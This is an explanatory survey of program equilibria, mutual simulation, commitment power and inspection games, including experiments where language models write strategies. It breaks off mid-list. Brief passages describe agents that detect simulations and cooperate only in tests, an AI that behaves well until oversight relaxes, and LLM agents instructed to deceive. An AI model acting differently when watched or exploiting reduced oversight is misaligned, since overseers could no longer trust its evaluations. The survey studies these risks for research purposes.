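In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which both players can evaluate each other. Each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting, as in the setting that Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss. In this "program game", two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea back to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

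The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit it, they get 3 each. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play only once.

Tennenholtz proved that equilibria of program games can give players any payoffs they could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, so some equilibria are unfair. For example, Bob might always cooperate while Alice cooperates only half the time, which gives her 4 on average and him 1.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

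If Bob's copy of CliqueBot contains an extra comment or a renamed variable, the two programs defect against each other, even though they work the same way. For this reason, Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers the CliqueBot equilibrium unlikely to arise in practice.

One alternative is to look for a proof of how the other program will behave. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that do this. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This looks circular, since each program's behaviour depends on what the other can prove. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate:

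1. Consider the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it exists, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
2. The programs' proof system can verify step 1. It can therefore prove that *if* the statement is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

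Real programs can't search forever, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result still holds if each program searches for proofs up to a large enough fixed length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such programs into a form that a computer can check.

Proofs are much harder to find for programs that weren't designed to be easy to analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

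### The commitment inside a program

Submitting a program is itself a commitment, so program equilibrium doesn't show that evaluation secures cooperation without commitment. Once Alice's program has verified that Bob's will cooperate, she would rather defect and get 5, but her program cooperates and she can't change it. If she could replace it after Bob's program had read it, she would, and Bob would have no reason to trust what his program had read.

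Players who submit programs are more committed than either player was in the trust game, where Alice could still decide whether to look and what to do about the result. CliqueBot, for example, commits its owner in advance to checking the other program, cooperating if the check succeeds and defecting if it fails.

Alice also has to bind herself to a rule that makes her cooperation depend on Bob's. If she could only commit to cooperating unconditionally, Bob would defect and she would get nothing. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that company bylaws and government constitutions can serve the same purpose as programs, provided the other side can read them and they are hard to change.

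### Simulating a player that simulates you

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of trying to prove something about it. The obvious rule is to copy whatever the simulated opponent does, but if both programs follow this rule, they simulate each other forever.

In Oesterheld's solution, each program cooperates without simulating with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the whole program in a few lines of Python.

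Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program, with *e* = 0.05. Each simulation has a 95% chance of starting another inside it, so the chain eventually ends, after 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the real program. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 3 each.

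Suppose Bob submits a program that always defects. Alice's program cooperates outright 5% of the time, which gives Bob 5. The other 95% of the time, it defects because his program does, which gives him 1. He averages 1.2 instead of 3. Defecting occasionally also leaves him worse off than cooperating, since a program that defects one time in ten averages 2.91.

A smaller *e* makes defection less profitable but the chain of simulations longer:

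| *e* | Average for a program that always defects | Simulations in an average chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 99 |

With these payoffs, *e* can be as high as one third. Above that, a program that sometimes defects does better than one that always cooperates.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Here the opponent's move in the simulation takes the place of the last move. Unlike CliqueBot, this program responds to behaviour, so it doesn't matter how Bob's code is written. It even cooperates with programs that rely on proofs.

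Sometimes only one player needs to simulate. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles, and Bob can either keep all $6 or return $4. In equilibrium, Bob's program always returns the $4. Alice's program simulates it twice and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times.

Two simulations are necessary because Bob's program can randomise. Suppose it returned the money three times in four. With one simulation, Alice would send the money three times in four, and Bob would average 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = $2.25, more than the $2 he gets from always returning it. With two simulations, his average would fall to $1.69.

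Evaluation can work here, despite the finding that unpredictable randomisation makes it useless in the trust game, because Alice's program has committed her to keeping the money after a single bad result. If Bob's program is fair 90% of the time, sending the money would still pay her $3.60 on average, more than the $3 she keeps, so without that commitment she would send it. The simulations also cost her nothing, so she has no reason to skip them.

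### More than two players

Oesterheld's program may never finish when there are three players. If it simulates both of the others, each simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. With *e* = 0.05, the formulas of Cooper and colleagues imply only about a 5% chance that the programs ever finish.

Simulating one opponent, picked at random, is enough in some games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a program can copy whichever opponent it simulates, because defecting punishes everyone. But if Alice can punish one opponent without hurting the other, she needs to know who defected first, because the opponent she sees defecting may only be punishing the third player.

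Cooper and colleagues solve this by using random numbers to set in advance how deep each program's simulations will go. The program reads a list of random numbers until it finds one below *e*. If this is the first number on the list, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, giving them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs are closer to the end of the list, so their own simulations cannot go as deep. They cannot detect that the list has been shortened. The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, but most of them are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can finish in a reasonable time.

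If all the programs read the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, for any number of players. They can also sustain outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are impossible. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

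- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- If only one runs off with the gold, he gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates each hire a lawyer, the lawyers enforce an equal split that leaves everyone with 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program runs off 75% of the time. Each of the others simulates him and hires a lawyer if the simulation shows him running off. But they draw their random numbers separately, so both hire a lawyer only 56% of the time, and one lawyer is useless. The first pirate averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others instead respond by trying to take the gold themselves. Both are more than he would get by cooperating. With shared random numbers, the others would detect his defection in the same cases, and the threat of lawyers would deter him from running off.

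Cooper and colleagues prove that more elaborate simulation-based programs can't secure full cooperation among the pirates either, unless they can punish an opponent by never finishing. This limit doesn't apply in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in other games.

### Watching a simulation together

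In program games, each player's program evaluates the other separately. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies AI agents that jointly watch a simulation of their interaction before they act.

A single simulation would not help the two players cooperate. Suppose two agents watch simulated copies of themselves play a prisoner's dilemma before they play it, and the copies see no simulation. Each agent knows it is real because it has watched a simulation, so it also knows that its choice cannot affect what the other has seen, and both defect.

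The simulation has to include further simulations. The procedure is:

1. With a small probability, say 5%, the device refuses to run a simulation and the agents act at once.
2. Otherwise it simulates the whole situation, including the device. The simulated agents may therefore also watch a simulation before they act.
3. When the simulation ends, the agents see what happened at every level inside it and then choose their own actions.
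4. Only the actions of the real agents affect anyone's payoff.

An agent that has watched several levels of simulation can't tell whether it is real or is itself in a simulation that others are watching. By the formula of Kovařík and colleagues, the chance that it is real is only 5%, however many levels it has seen.

This doubt can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at some level below them. If an agent defects and is real, it gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it is in a simulation, the real agents will see the defection and defect too, so it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. On average, defecting changes its payoff by 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.8. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the device runs a simulation at least half the time.

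Kovařík and colleagues prove that this procedure is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation, which finishes first, corresponds to the first round, and the real interaction corresponds to the last. The players are in effect playing a game of unknown length in which only the last round counts, and each round they reach has a 5% chance of being the last. Every strategy earns the same average payoff here as in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts 5% less than the one before.

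Results about repeated games therefore apply here too, including the unwelcome ones. Both agents can still defect in every simulation and in reality. One agent can also extort the other, for instance by threatening to defect unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

Joint simulation requires less commitment than a program game. The agents don't have to follow a rule they would rather break, because cooperating is in each agent's interest when it chooses. But the people they act for must still delegate their decisions to agents the device can simulate, and must not overrule those agents after the simulation.

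This requires some goodwill, because every player has to agree to take part. Kovařík and colleagues expect players to agree only if the resulting equilibrium is better for all of them than what would happen otherwise. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma can gain, but someone who already does well at another player's expense can refuse. In an earlier version of the paper, Kovařík and colleagues considered several ways of letting players choose whether to simulate and reported that these do not change the strategic situation in any important way.

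The agents must also be unable to tell reality from a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent could always find an experiment that exposes a simulation. If both agents could do this reliably, they would cooperate in every simulation and defect in reality, much like the Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions only during tests.

### Players whose intentions show

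Neither player has to run an evaluation if their intentions are already partly visible. Halpern and Pass developed this idea in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018). In ordinary game theory, if Bob secretly changes his mind, Alice's choice stays the same, but if Bob is translucent, he thinks Alice might notice the change and respond.

Suppose Alice and Bob both plan to cooperate, but if Bob decides to defect, Alice will notice with probability *a* and defect too. His expected payoff from defecting is then 5(1 − *a*) + *a* = 5 − 4*a*, which is less than 3 if *a* is more than one half. Capraro and Halpern have used this idea, called translucency, to explain why people cooperate in social dilemma experiments. It fits paid evaluation less well than it fits people reading each other's faces, because Alice does not decide whether to look and pays nothing for what she sees.

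### When simulation costs something

In the models of mutual simulation above, programs can simulate each other at no cost. The following argument adds a cost. It is a calculation from the payoffs above, not a published result.

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit Oesterheld's program with *e* = 0.05, and each simulation costs 0.01. Each player pays for every simulation in the chain their own program starts, and a chain has 19 simulations on average. Each player then gets 3 − 0.19 = 2.81 on average.

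Bob can do better by submitting a program that always cooperates. Alice's program simulates it and cooperates in response, so Bob gets the full 3. Bob gains from this switch at any positive cost, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are no longer an equilibrium. Once Bob's program always cooperates, Alice does best to submit one that always defects, which earns her 5. This is the argument about skipped evaluation in the trust game, applied to both players.

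A mixture of programs might still support some cooperation. If players could choose only among Oesterheld's program, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, there would be an equilibrium in which they chose these about 50%, 40% and 10% of the time and averaged 2.69. But a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate would average 2.80 against this mixture, so the equilibrium disappears once players can submit any program. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much evaluation costs.

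Alice's program could check whether Bob's simulates, and defect if it doesn't. Whether this works depends on how her program checks.

CliqueBot passes this test. Suppose comparing the two programs costs 0.01. If Bob submits a program that cooperates without comparing, it differs from Alice's, so hers defects and he gets nothing. He gets 2.99 if he submits CliqueBot too. The equilibrium holds as long as the comparison costs no more than 2, but it is as fragile as before.

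A program that only simulates has more difficulty distinguishing a program that copies its opponent's move from one that always cooperates, because both do the same thing when they play against it. It could tell them apart by also running Bob's program against one that always defects. Oesterheld's program would usually defect in that test, while an unconditional cooperator would still cooperate. But the extra test has its own cost, and Bob can leave it out of his program and still pass Alice's. If both players leave it out, they are using Oesterheld's original program again and have the same problem as before.

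Alice's program might do better to monitor *how* Bob's program reaches its answer. Some of the programs designed by Cooper and colleagues already record whether a simulated program has used its private random numbers. A program could likewise record whether its opponent has run a proper simulation. If this check added nothing to the cost of simulating, Bob would save nothing by leaving it out. Shared random numbers would help, because both programs could use them to determine when a simulation was due.

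Glass describes a closely related problem that arises even when checking is free. If everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as those who cooperate only with cooperators. The unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common, and each one makes defection more profitable. If checking has a cost, they earn more than the conditional cooperators, which makes the problem worse.

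Glass considers two kinds of strategy that could prevent this. One punishes anyone who cooperates with defectors. The other treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, which reduces the payoff from exploiting unconditional cooperators. The two work against each other, because the first punishes unconditional cooperators and the second punishes anyone who does that.

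Cooperation can survive even when players' payoffs shrink the longer their programs run. Lance Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this case in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*. His result is consistent with the argument above, which shows that a particular pair of programs fails, because a folk theorem requires only that some programs sustain each outcome.

### One-sided and mutual evaluation

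The two kinds of evaluation differ in what they require of the players as well as in what they achieve:

| | One-sided simulation | Program game | Recursive joint simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is exposed** | The evaluated player | Both players | Both players |
| **Timing** | The evaluated player's choice is fixed first, and the evaluator then chooses freely | Both programs are fixed before either acts | The agents watch the simulations, then act at the same time |
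| **Cost** | The evaluator pays each time | Usually none in the models | None in the model |
| **Cooperative equilibria** | In the trust game, the evaluated player sometimes defects | Both can cooperate with certainty | Both can cooperate with certainty |
| **Bad equilibria that remain** | No deal in the trust game | Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma | Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma |

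Cooperation is certain in the last two columns, but the players in those models evaluate for free, and in program games they can also commit to a conditional rule. These results therefore aren't evidence that mutual evaluation works better than one-sided evaluation.

Mutual evaluation also exposes more private information. Bob's password was unsafe when Alice could easily simulate him, and in a program game Alice's would be unsafe too. Kovařík and colleagues argue that full exposure shouldn't be necessary in practice, just as people can keep their bank passwords private and still show that they don't plan to betray someone.

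Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of its opponent's code. They tested a library of programs in the prisoner's dilemma and found that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

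### Language models in open-source games

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games by hand. Language models can now write them, and researchers have begun to test what happens when they do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% when the names in the code were replaced with random strings. Models did worse on programs that randomise. Newer models may well do better on all these tests.

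Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The agents then saw the results and their opponent's program and wrote new programs, repeating this ten times in each run. The researchers told some agents just to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

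The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round of writing and much less after that. The agents increasingly wrote simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. They still adapted to their opponents between rounds, and a language model classified only about 10% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In a simulation of evolution based on the agents' payoffs, populations of non-deceptive agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over.

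These results are weak evidence about whether reading code can secure cooperation in a game played once. The programs met for ten rounds at a time, so the agents could use ordinary reciprocity instead, and they largely switched to it. Reading was free, so the decline in code reading isn't evidence that the agents were avoiding a cost. A better test would have the programs play a single round and charge them for each simulation.

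Glass's experiment uses written descriptions of strategies instead of programs, and each game has a single round. One player, the dictator, reads the other's description and then either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decides which of these the dictator's strategy implies. Glass ran a tournament in which each of nine strategies played as dictator against all nine, including itself.

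The most successful strategy, "Mirror", shares with anyone who would share with it, and eight of the nine dictators shared with it. Five shared with the strategy that always shares, which came second to last. Only one shared with the strategy that always takes everything, which came last. This fits the theory that conditional cooperation does well when players can read each other's strategies. But the ranking depends on which strategies took part, and Glass's pool included one that punishes unconditional sharing.

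The tournament also shows how a language model handles the regress that Oesterheld's program was designed to avoid. When Mirror plays against itself, its written rule is equally consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. The model's answer was that both share, and it reached this without running any simulation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a similar use of language models, as approximate interpreters of an opponent's policy. This avoids the infinite chain of simulations, but the players have to trust the interpreter's judgement, which is less reliable than running the other program.

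## How much commitment evaluation needs, and what can replace it

In a program game, both players can cooperate with certainty because their programs bind them to a conditional rule. Alice has no such program when she deals with Bobble, but she may still be able to keep a small promise. Most people would lend a friend $10 on a promise alone but would want a contract before lending $100,000.

A player's commitment power is the largest temptation, measured in payoff, that they can credibly promise to resist. Kovařík has described this informally as the player announcing an action and choosing a penalty, which they lose if they then do something else. Suppose Alice wants Bob to deliver a package. If he delivers it, she gains 50 and he gains 10. If he steals it, she loses 100 and he gains 25. Bob can credibly promise to deliver if his commitment power is at least 15, the extra payoff he would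 get from stealing it.

Commitment power also has a price. Bob might keep his word without a contract when the temptation to break it is at most 5, and a lawyer might charge 100 for a contract that binds him against much larger temptations. The contract would make him trustworthy, but it costs ten times what he earns from the delivery, so he won't buy it.

Kovařík proposes to judge evaluation by costs like these. The method is to pick a good outcome and find the lowest-cost mix of promises, contracts, reputation and other tools that would secure it. Evaluation is useful to the extent that it lowers that cost.

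### The delivery example

In a version of the delivery story with higher stakes, Bob gains 900 by stealing the package. Without evaluation, two promises could secure the delivery. Bob could promise not to steal, which would mean forgoing the 900. Or Alice could threaten to beat him up if he steals, but few people could make that threat credible, because carrying it out would risk prison, which Alice counts as a loss of 100,000.

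Now suppose that Bob sends a robot and Alice can pay a programmer 100 to inspect its code. If she commits to the inspection, Bob does best to send an honest robot. Her commitment only has to be strong enough to keep her from skipping the inspection to save 100.

Evaluation requires one-ninth of the commitment power that Bob's own promise did, which was 900. The thousandfold improvement comes from comparing evaluation with revenge, which requires more commitment power than the promise. In Alice's deal with Bobble, evaluation reduces the requirement from 125 to 7, the programmer's fee. However, Alice pays for an inspection at every delivery, whereas a promise that Bob keeps costs him nothing further. If Bob could bind himself cheaply, they would do better without the inspection.

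Kovařík presents this as an informal argument, and nobody has yet turned it into a general theory. *Open Problems*, a list of research questions about the limits of AI evaluation, reports that the trust game is fully worked out but that attempts to go beyond it have failed. Standard leader-follower models let one player commit completely, but in the interesting cases both players make limited promises. A successful theory would show when evaluation reduces the commitment power players need. It should also reproduce the known results for trust games, zero-sum games and games where cooperation depends on a secret.

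One partial result is that if Alice has commitment power *x* and Bobble has none, they can only reach outcomes where Alice could gain at most *x* by switching strategy and Bobble could gain nothing by switching. "Always simulate, always cooperate" meets this condition when *x* is 7.

Less commitment power also helps. Suppose Alice can promise to pay a penalty of *x* whenever she trusts an AI without simulating it, where *x* is less than 7. The payoffs then imply that Bobble defects with probability (7 − *x*)/100 and that Alice's average payoff is 16.25 + *x*/4. A penalty of 5 cuts Bobble's defection rate from 7% to 2% and raises Alice's average payoff from 16.25 to 17.5.

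Whether the equilibrium with no deal survives also depends on what Alice promises. If she promises never to trust an AI without checking it, the equilibrium survives because she can still walk out. If she promises to check every AI that Bobble sends, and the penalty for breaking that promise is above 7, walking out without checking leaves her worse off than checking. Bobble then knows that she will check an honest AI and accept it, so the equilibrium with no deal disappears.

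### The best rate to announce

Alice can do better than promising to simulate every time. She could announce that she will simulate at random, with probability just above five in six, and otherwise trust Bobble without simulating. A theft would then earn Bobble slightly less than 25 on average, so it would always cooperate.

| | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|
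| No commitment | 5 times in 6 | 7% | 16.25 |
| Commitment to simulate every time | always | never | 18 |
| Commitment to the best rate | just over 5 times in 6 | never | about 19.2 |

When Alice commits to the best simulation rate, she simulates almost exactly as often as she does without commitment, so she pays about the same in fees. She gains because Bobble stops defecting.

Researchers who study arms control and other inspections call this inspector leadership, an idea Michael Maschler introduced in 1966. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over time, and finds the same pattern as in the trust game. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without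 commitment, but with commitment the other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, also states that commitment raises the inspector's payoff.

Promising to simulate at random is harder than promising to simulate every time. Alice can prove that she will simulate a particular AI by showing Bobble the programmer's receipt. But if she shows receipts for only five deals in six, Bobble will steal in the one without a receipt. She has to choose at random after Bobble sends the AI, and Bobble needs a way to verify that she acted on the result. Whenever the result is to simulate, she is also tempted to skip the simulation and save the whole fee of 7, just as she would be if she had promised to simulate every time.

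False alarms make the promise even harder to keep. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the other party complies if the inspector announces the procedure in advance, even when inspections can wrongly indicate a violation. But an inspector who is certain of compliance knows that every alarm is false, and so has little reason to act on one.

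Suppose that 10% of honest AIs fail Alice's test and 10% of thieves pass it. Without commitment, she averages 12.2. If she could commit to testing at the best rate and refusing every AI that fails, the payoffs imply that Bobble would always be honest and she would average about 16. But she would then know that every AI she refused was honest and would have earned her 25. She therefore has to commit to giving up that 25 each time an AI fails, as well as to paying the fee of 7 for each test.

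### Committing to a pass mark

Unpredictable randomisation creates a similar difficulty even when the evaluation makes no mistakes. In the delivery example, a promise to inspect is enough because Bob can send only an honest robot or one that will steal. Kovařík acknowledges that Alice may need more commitment power if Bob can send a robot with a small chance of stealing.

In the 2024 trust game, an honest deal earns Alice and Bob 20 each, and a theft moves 100 from Alice to Bob. To benefit from simulation, Alice must commit to more than running it. If she promises only to simulate every time, at a cost of 2, Bob sends a robot that deals honestly 83.3% of the time. Trusting that robot earns her 0 on average, so she ends up with −2 after the cost of simulating.

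She also needs a pass mark, the lowest probability of cooperation that she will accept after evaluating. The following figures are calculations from the payoffs, not published results. If Alice can bind herself to a pass mark of *p*, Bob sends a robot that cooperates with probability *p* and no more. Before the cost of simulation, she earns

120*p* − 100

If Bob sends a robot that falls just short, trusting it would still earn her almost this much, while refusing it earns her nothing. The same formula therefore gives the size of the temptation she has to resist. In effect, each extra unit of commitment power raises her payoff by one unit, up to a limit of 20.

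| Pass mark | Alice's earnings before costs, and the temptation she must resist | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 0 | 33.3 |
| 85% | 2 | 32 |
| 90% | 8 | 28 |
| 95% | 14 | 24 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

Alice needs a commitment power of 20, ten times the cost of simulation, to secure complete honesty. This is still much less than the 80 Bob would need to promise honesty without evaluation.

Alice gains more from being able to commit to a pass mark than from being able to commit to simulating. Suppose she can commit to a pass mark of 90% but not to simulating. In equilibrium, Bob sends the 90% robot 98% of the time and a pure thief otherwise. Alice simulates 72% of the time and trusts the robot without simulating the rest of the time, for an average payoff of 5.8. If she could also commit to simulating slightly more than 72% of the time, Bob would stop sending thieves and her average would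 rise to about 6.6. If she could commit only to simulating, she would do better to stay out of the deal.

Bob could solve the problem himself by promising not to use robots that randomise. Kovařík mentions this possibility without working it out. If Alice trusts any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, Bob gains 13.3 by replacing an honest robot with one that cooperates exactly 83.3% of the time, so he has to keep his promise despite that incentive. Alice also has to be able to tell whether he has kept it, and a robot that randomises very rarely may be hard to distinguish from one that never does.

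### Paying in advance and hiring an auditor

If Alice can't rely on her own resolve, she can make sure that skipping the evaluation saves her nothing. The simplest way is to pay the programmer a nonrefundable fee in advance. Then even slight doubt about Bobble gives her a reason to read the report.

She can also pay in advance without revealing which AIs she will check. Suppose she expects 600 deals and buys 501 simulations, which she will assign at random once the AIs arrive. Bobble can see the total but not the assignment. A theft succeeds in 99 of the 600 deals, so it is worth 24.75 on average, and Bobble does better by being honest. Alice averages about 19.2, as she would with the best announced rate. Economists have considered such arrangements for audits, including in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*.

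The remaining risk is that Alice, or someone acting for her, uses the budget badly. Melumad and Mookherjee consider a government that can commit to totals, such as its overall audit budget, but not to how much it spends auditing each taxpayer, because outsiders can't verify those details. If the government makes the detailed decisions itself, it usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can do as well as with full commitment by delegating those decisions to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals.

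Alice could similarly pay an agency a little more than its costs for each simulation it completes, up to 501 simulations. The agency would then want to run all 501, even if it never found a thief.

Paying inspectors for the thefts they uncover could have the opposite effect. In Rauhut and Junker's inspection game, an inspection costs 5 and uncovering a theft earns the inspector 10, but the inspector gains nothing when people obey. If this inspector could announce an inspection rate, the most profitable one would be slightly below 83%. The citizen would then steal every time, and the inspector would gain almost 4.2 on average. At a rate slightly above 83%, the citizen would obey and the inspector would lose 4.2 on average. The power to commit therefore deters theft only if whoever holds it gains when people obey.

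An auditor might also accept a bribe. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes that the government allow auditors excess profits and revoke the licences of those it catches helping people evade tax. In the paper's model, this keeps taxpayers honest at a low audit rate.

The licence gives the auditor commitment power. Suppose an auditor who takes a bribe has a 10% chance of losing a licence worth 1,000. The expected loss is 100, so the auditor will refuse any smaller bribe. Bobble gains 125 by getting a thief past the auditor instead of sending an honest AI, so the licence would have to be worth more than 1,250 to rule out every bribe Bobble would want to pay. The government also has to keep checking the auditors, which raises the question of commitment again.

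### Subsidies and legal duties

A regulator could change the incentives of either Bobble or Alice. The regulator would have to fine Bobble at least 125 for each theft to make it honest without any evaluation. A subsidy or fine of slightly more than 7 is enough to make Alice evaluate. Kovařík suggests that inducing Alice to evaluate may be the cheaper option.

A duty to evaluate can cost more than a fine. A fine that deters every theft costs nothing, because Bobble never has to pay it, while evaluation costs about 5.8 per deal even at the best rate. A duty to evaluate is therefore most useful when the law can't easily punish theft, perhaps because Bobble can leave the country with the money.

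The regulator also has to check whether Alice did the required evaluation. If the fine for skipping one is 700, the regulator needs to check slightly more than 1% of deals. Because these checks never find a violation, the regulator may be tempted to stop them, but checking a receipt in one deal out of a hundred costs little. However, a receipt doesn't show whether the evaluation was careful.

### Repeated dealings

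Repetition gives Bobble a reason to be honest, because a theft ends the relationship. But if both sides know which deal will be the last, Bobble will steal in that one, and trust unravels back to the first deal, as it did with the AI that remembered its earlier tests. Kovařík suggests that evaluations near the end could prevent this.

The payoffs show how few she would need. Suppose *n* deals remain, including the current one. Honesty earns Bobble 25*n* in total, while a theft earns 150 if Alice doesn't simulate and nothing if she does. Bobble has no reason to steal if she simulates with probability of at least

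1 − *n*/6

She therefore needs no simulations until five deals remain. Her simulation rate then has to rise from one in six to five in six by the last deal, for a total of 2.5 simulations on average. Over 20 deals, the simulations cost her 17.5 in total, and she averages about 24.1 per deal. If the 20 deals were with 20 different companies, she would need almost 17 simulations.

Alice still has to commit to these simulations. As Kovařík points out, she expects Bobble to be honest in the last deal, so she would rather save the fee.

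If the relationship has no known end, repetition can also commit Alice to simulating. Suppose each deal has a two-thirds chance of being followed by another, so she and Bobble always expect three deals, counting the current one. She then has to simulate half the time, and each deal earns her 21.5 on average. If Bobble can see when she skips a simulation that was due, and the two stop dealing with each other afterwards, skipping it would save her 7 but lose her 43 in expected future earnings.

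Reputation can do the same when Bobble deals with many customers, as long as each learns how it treated the others. A test too unreliable to justify trust on its own may also be enough when the company has a fairly good record.

### Checking less as trust grows

People often check a new partner closely at first and less often later. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this habit can survive in competition with other strategies. It defines trusting players as those who check less often.

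In the model, two players meet for 50 rounds on average, and each must give up some payoff to find out whether the other has just cooperated. A player using the trusting strategy starts with tit for tat, checking every round. Once they have seen three more acts of cooperation than of defection, they cooperate and check only a quarter of the time. If they then discover a defection, they return to tit for tat for good. The trusting strategy competes with four others: ordinary tit for tat, always cooperating, always defecting, and a betrayal strategy of cooperating until the other player trusts you and then defecting every round. Players in a population of 100 tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

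In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most successful overall at intermediate checking costs. Adding it and the betrayer to the population increased cooperation at every cost that Perret and colleagues tried. An example helps to explain why. If mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round and a check costs 0.25, two players using tit for tat each lose 12.5 points to checks over 50 rounds, while two trusting players each lose about 3.7. A betrayer can defect about four times before a trusting player notices. By the paper's formulas, the betrayer earns about 10 points, compared with 46 for a trusting player who meets another.

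Too much trust weakens this protection. If a trusting player checks only 4% of the time, the betrayer earns about 45 and the trusting players about 49. Perret and colleagues found that checking this rarely reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in games with less temptation to defect. In the stag hunt, trust made little difference unless players sometimes made mistakes. Mistakes do less damage to a trusting player than to tit for tat, because the trusting player overlooks many of them while tit for tat retaliates against each one.

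The model doesn't remove the need for commitment, because a trusting player follows a fixed rule and can't decide to stop checking. A player who always cooperates and never checks earns 50 with trusting players, more than the trusting players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, such players remain rare because defectors exploit them. Perret and colleagues also fix the checking rate, though they acknowledge that it should be free to evolve. If it were, players who checked slightly less would earn slightly more until betrayal became profitable, as in the argument about Alice's fee.

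The players also check past actions, so this is closer to an audit than to inspecting an AI before a deal. Perret and colleagues compare the betrayer to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. If such a system could do irreversible harm in one round, four unnoticed defections would be far too many.

### Alternatives for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare several of these alternatives by having six language models play the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

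The models played each game without any help and with four kinds of support:

- Repetition let them play the same opponent again, with an 80% chance of another round.
- Reputation gave them a new opponent each round and showed them that opponent's recent history.
- Mediation let them hand their decision to a third party with a published plan, which could depend on who else had done so.
- Contracts let them agree to payments that depended on what each player did.

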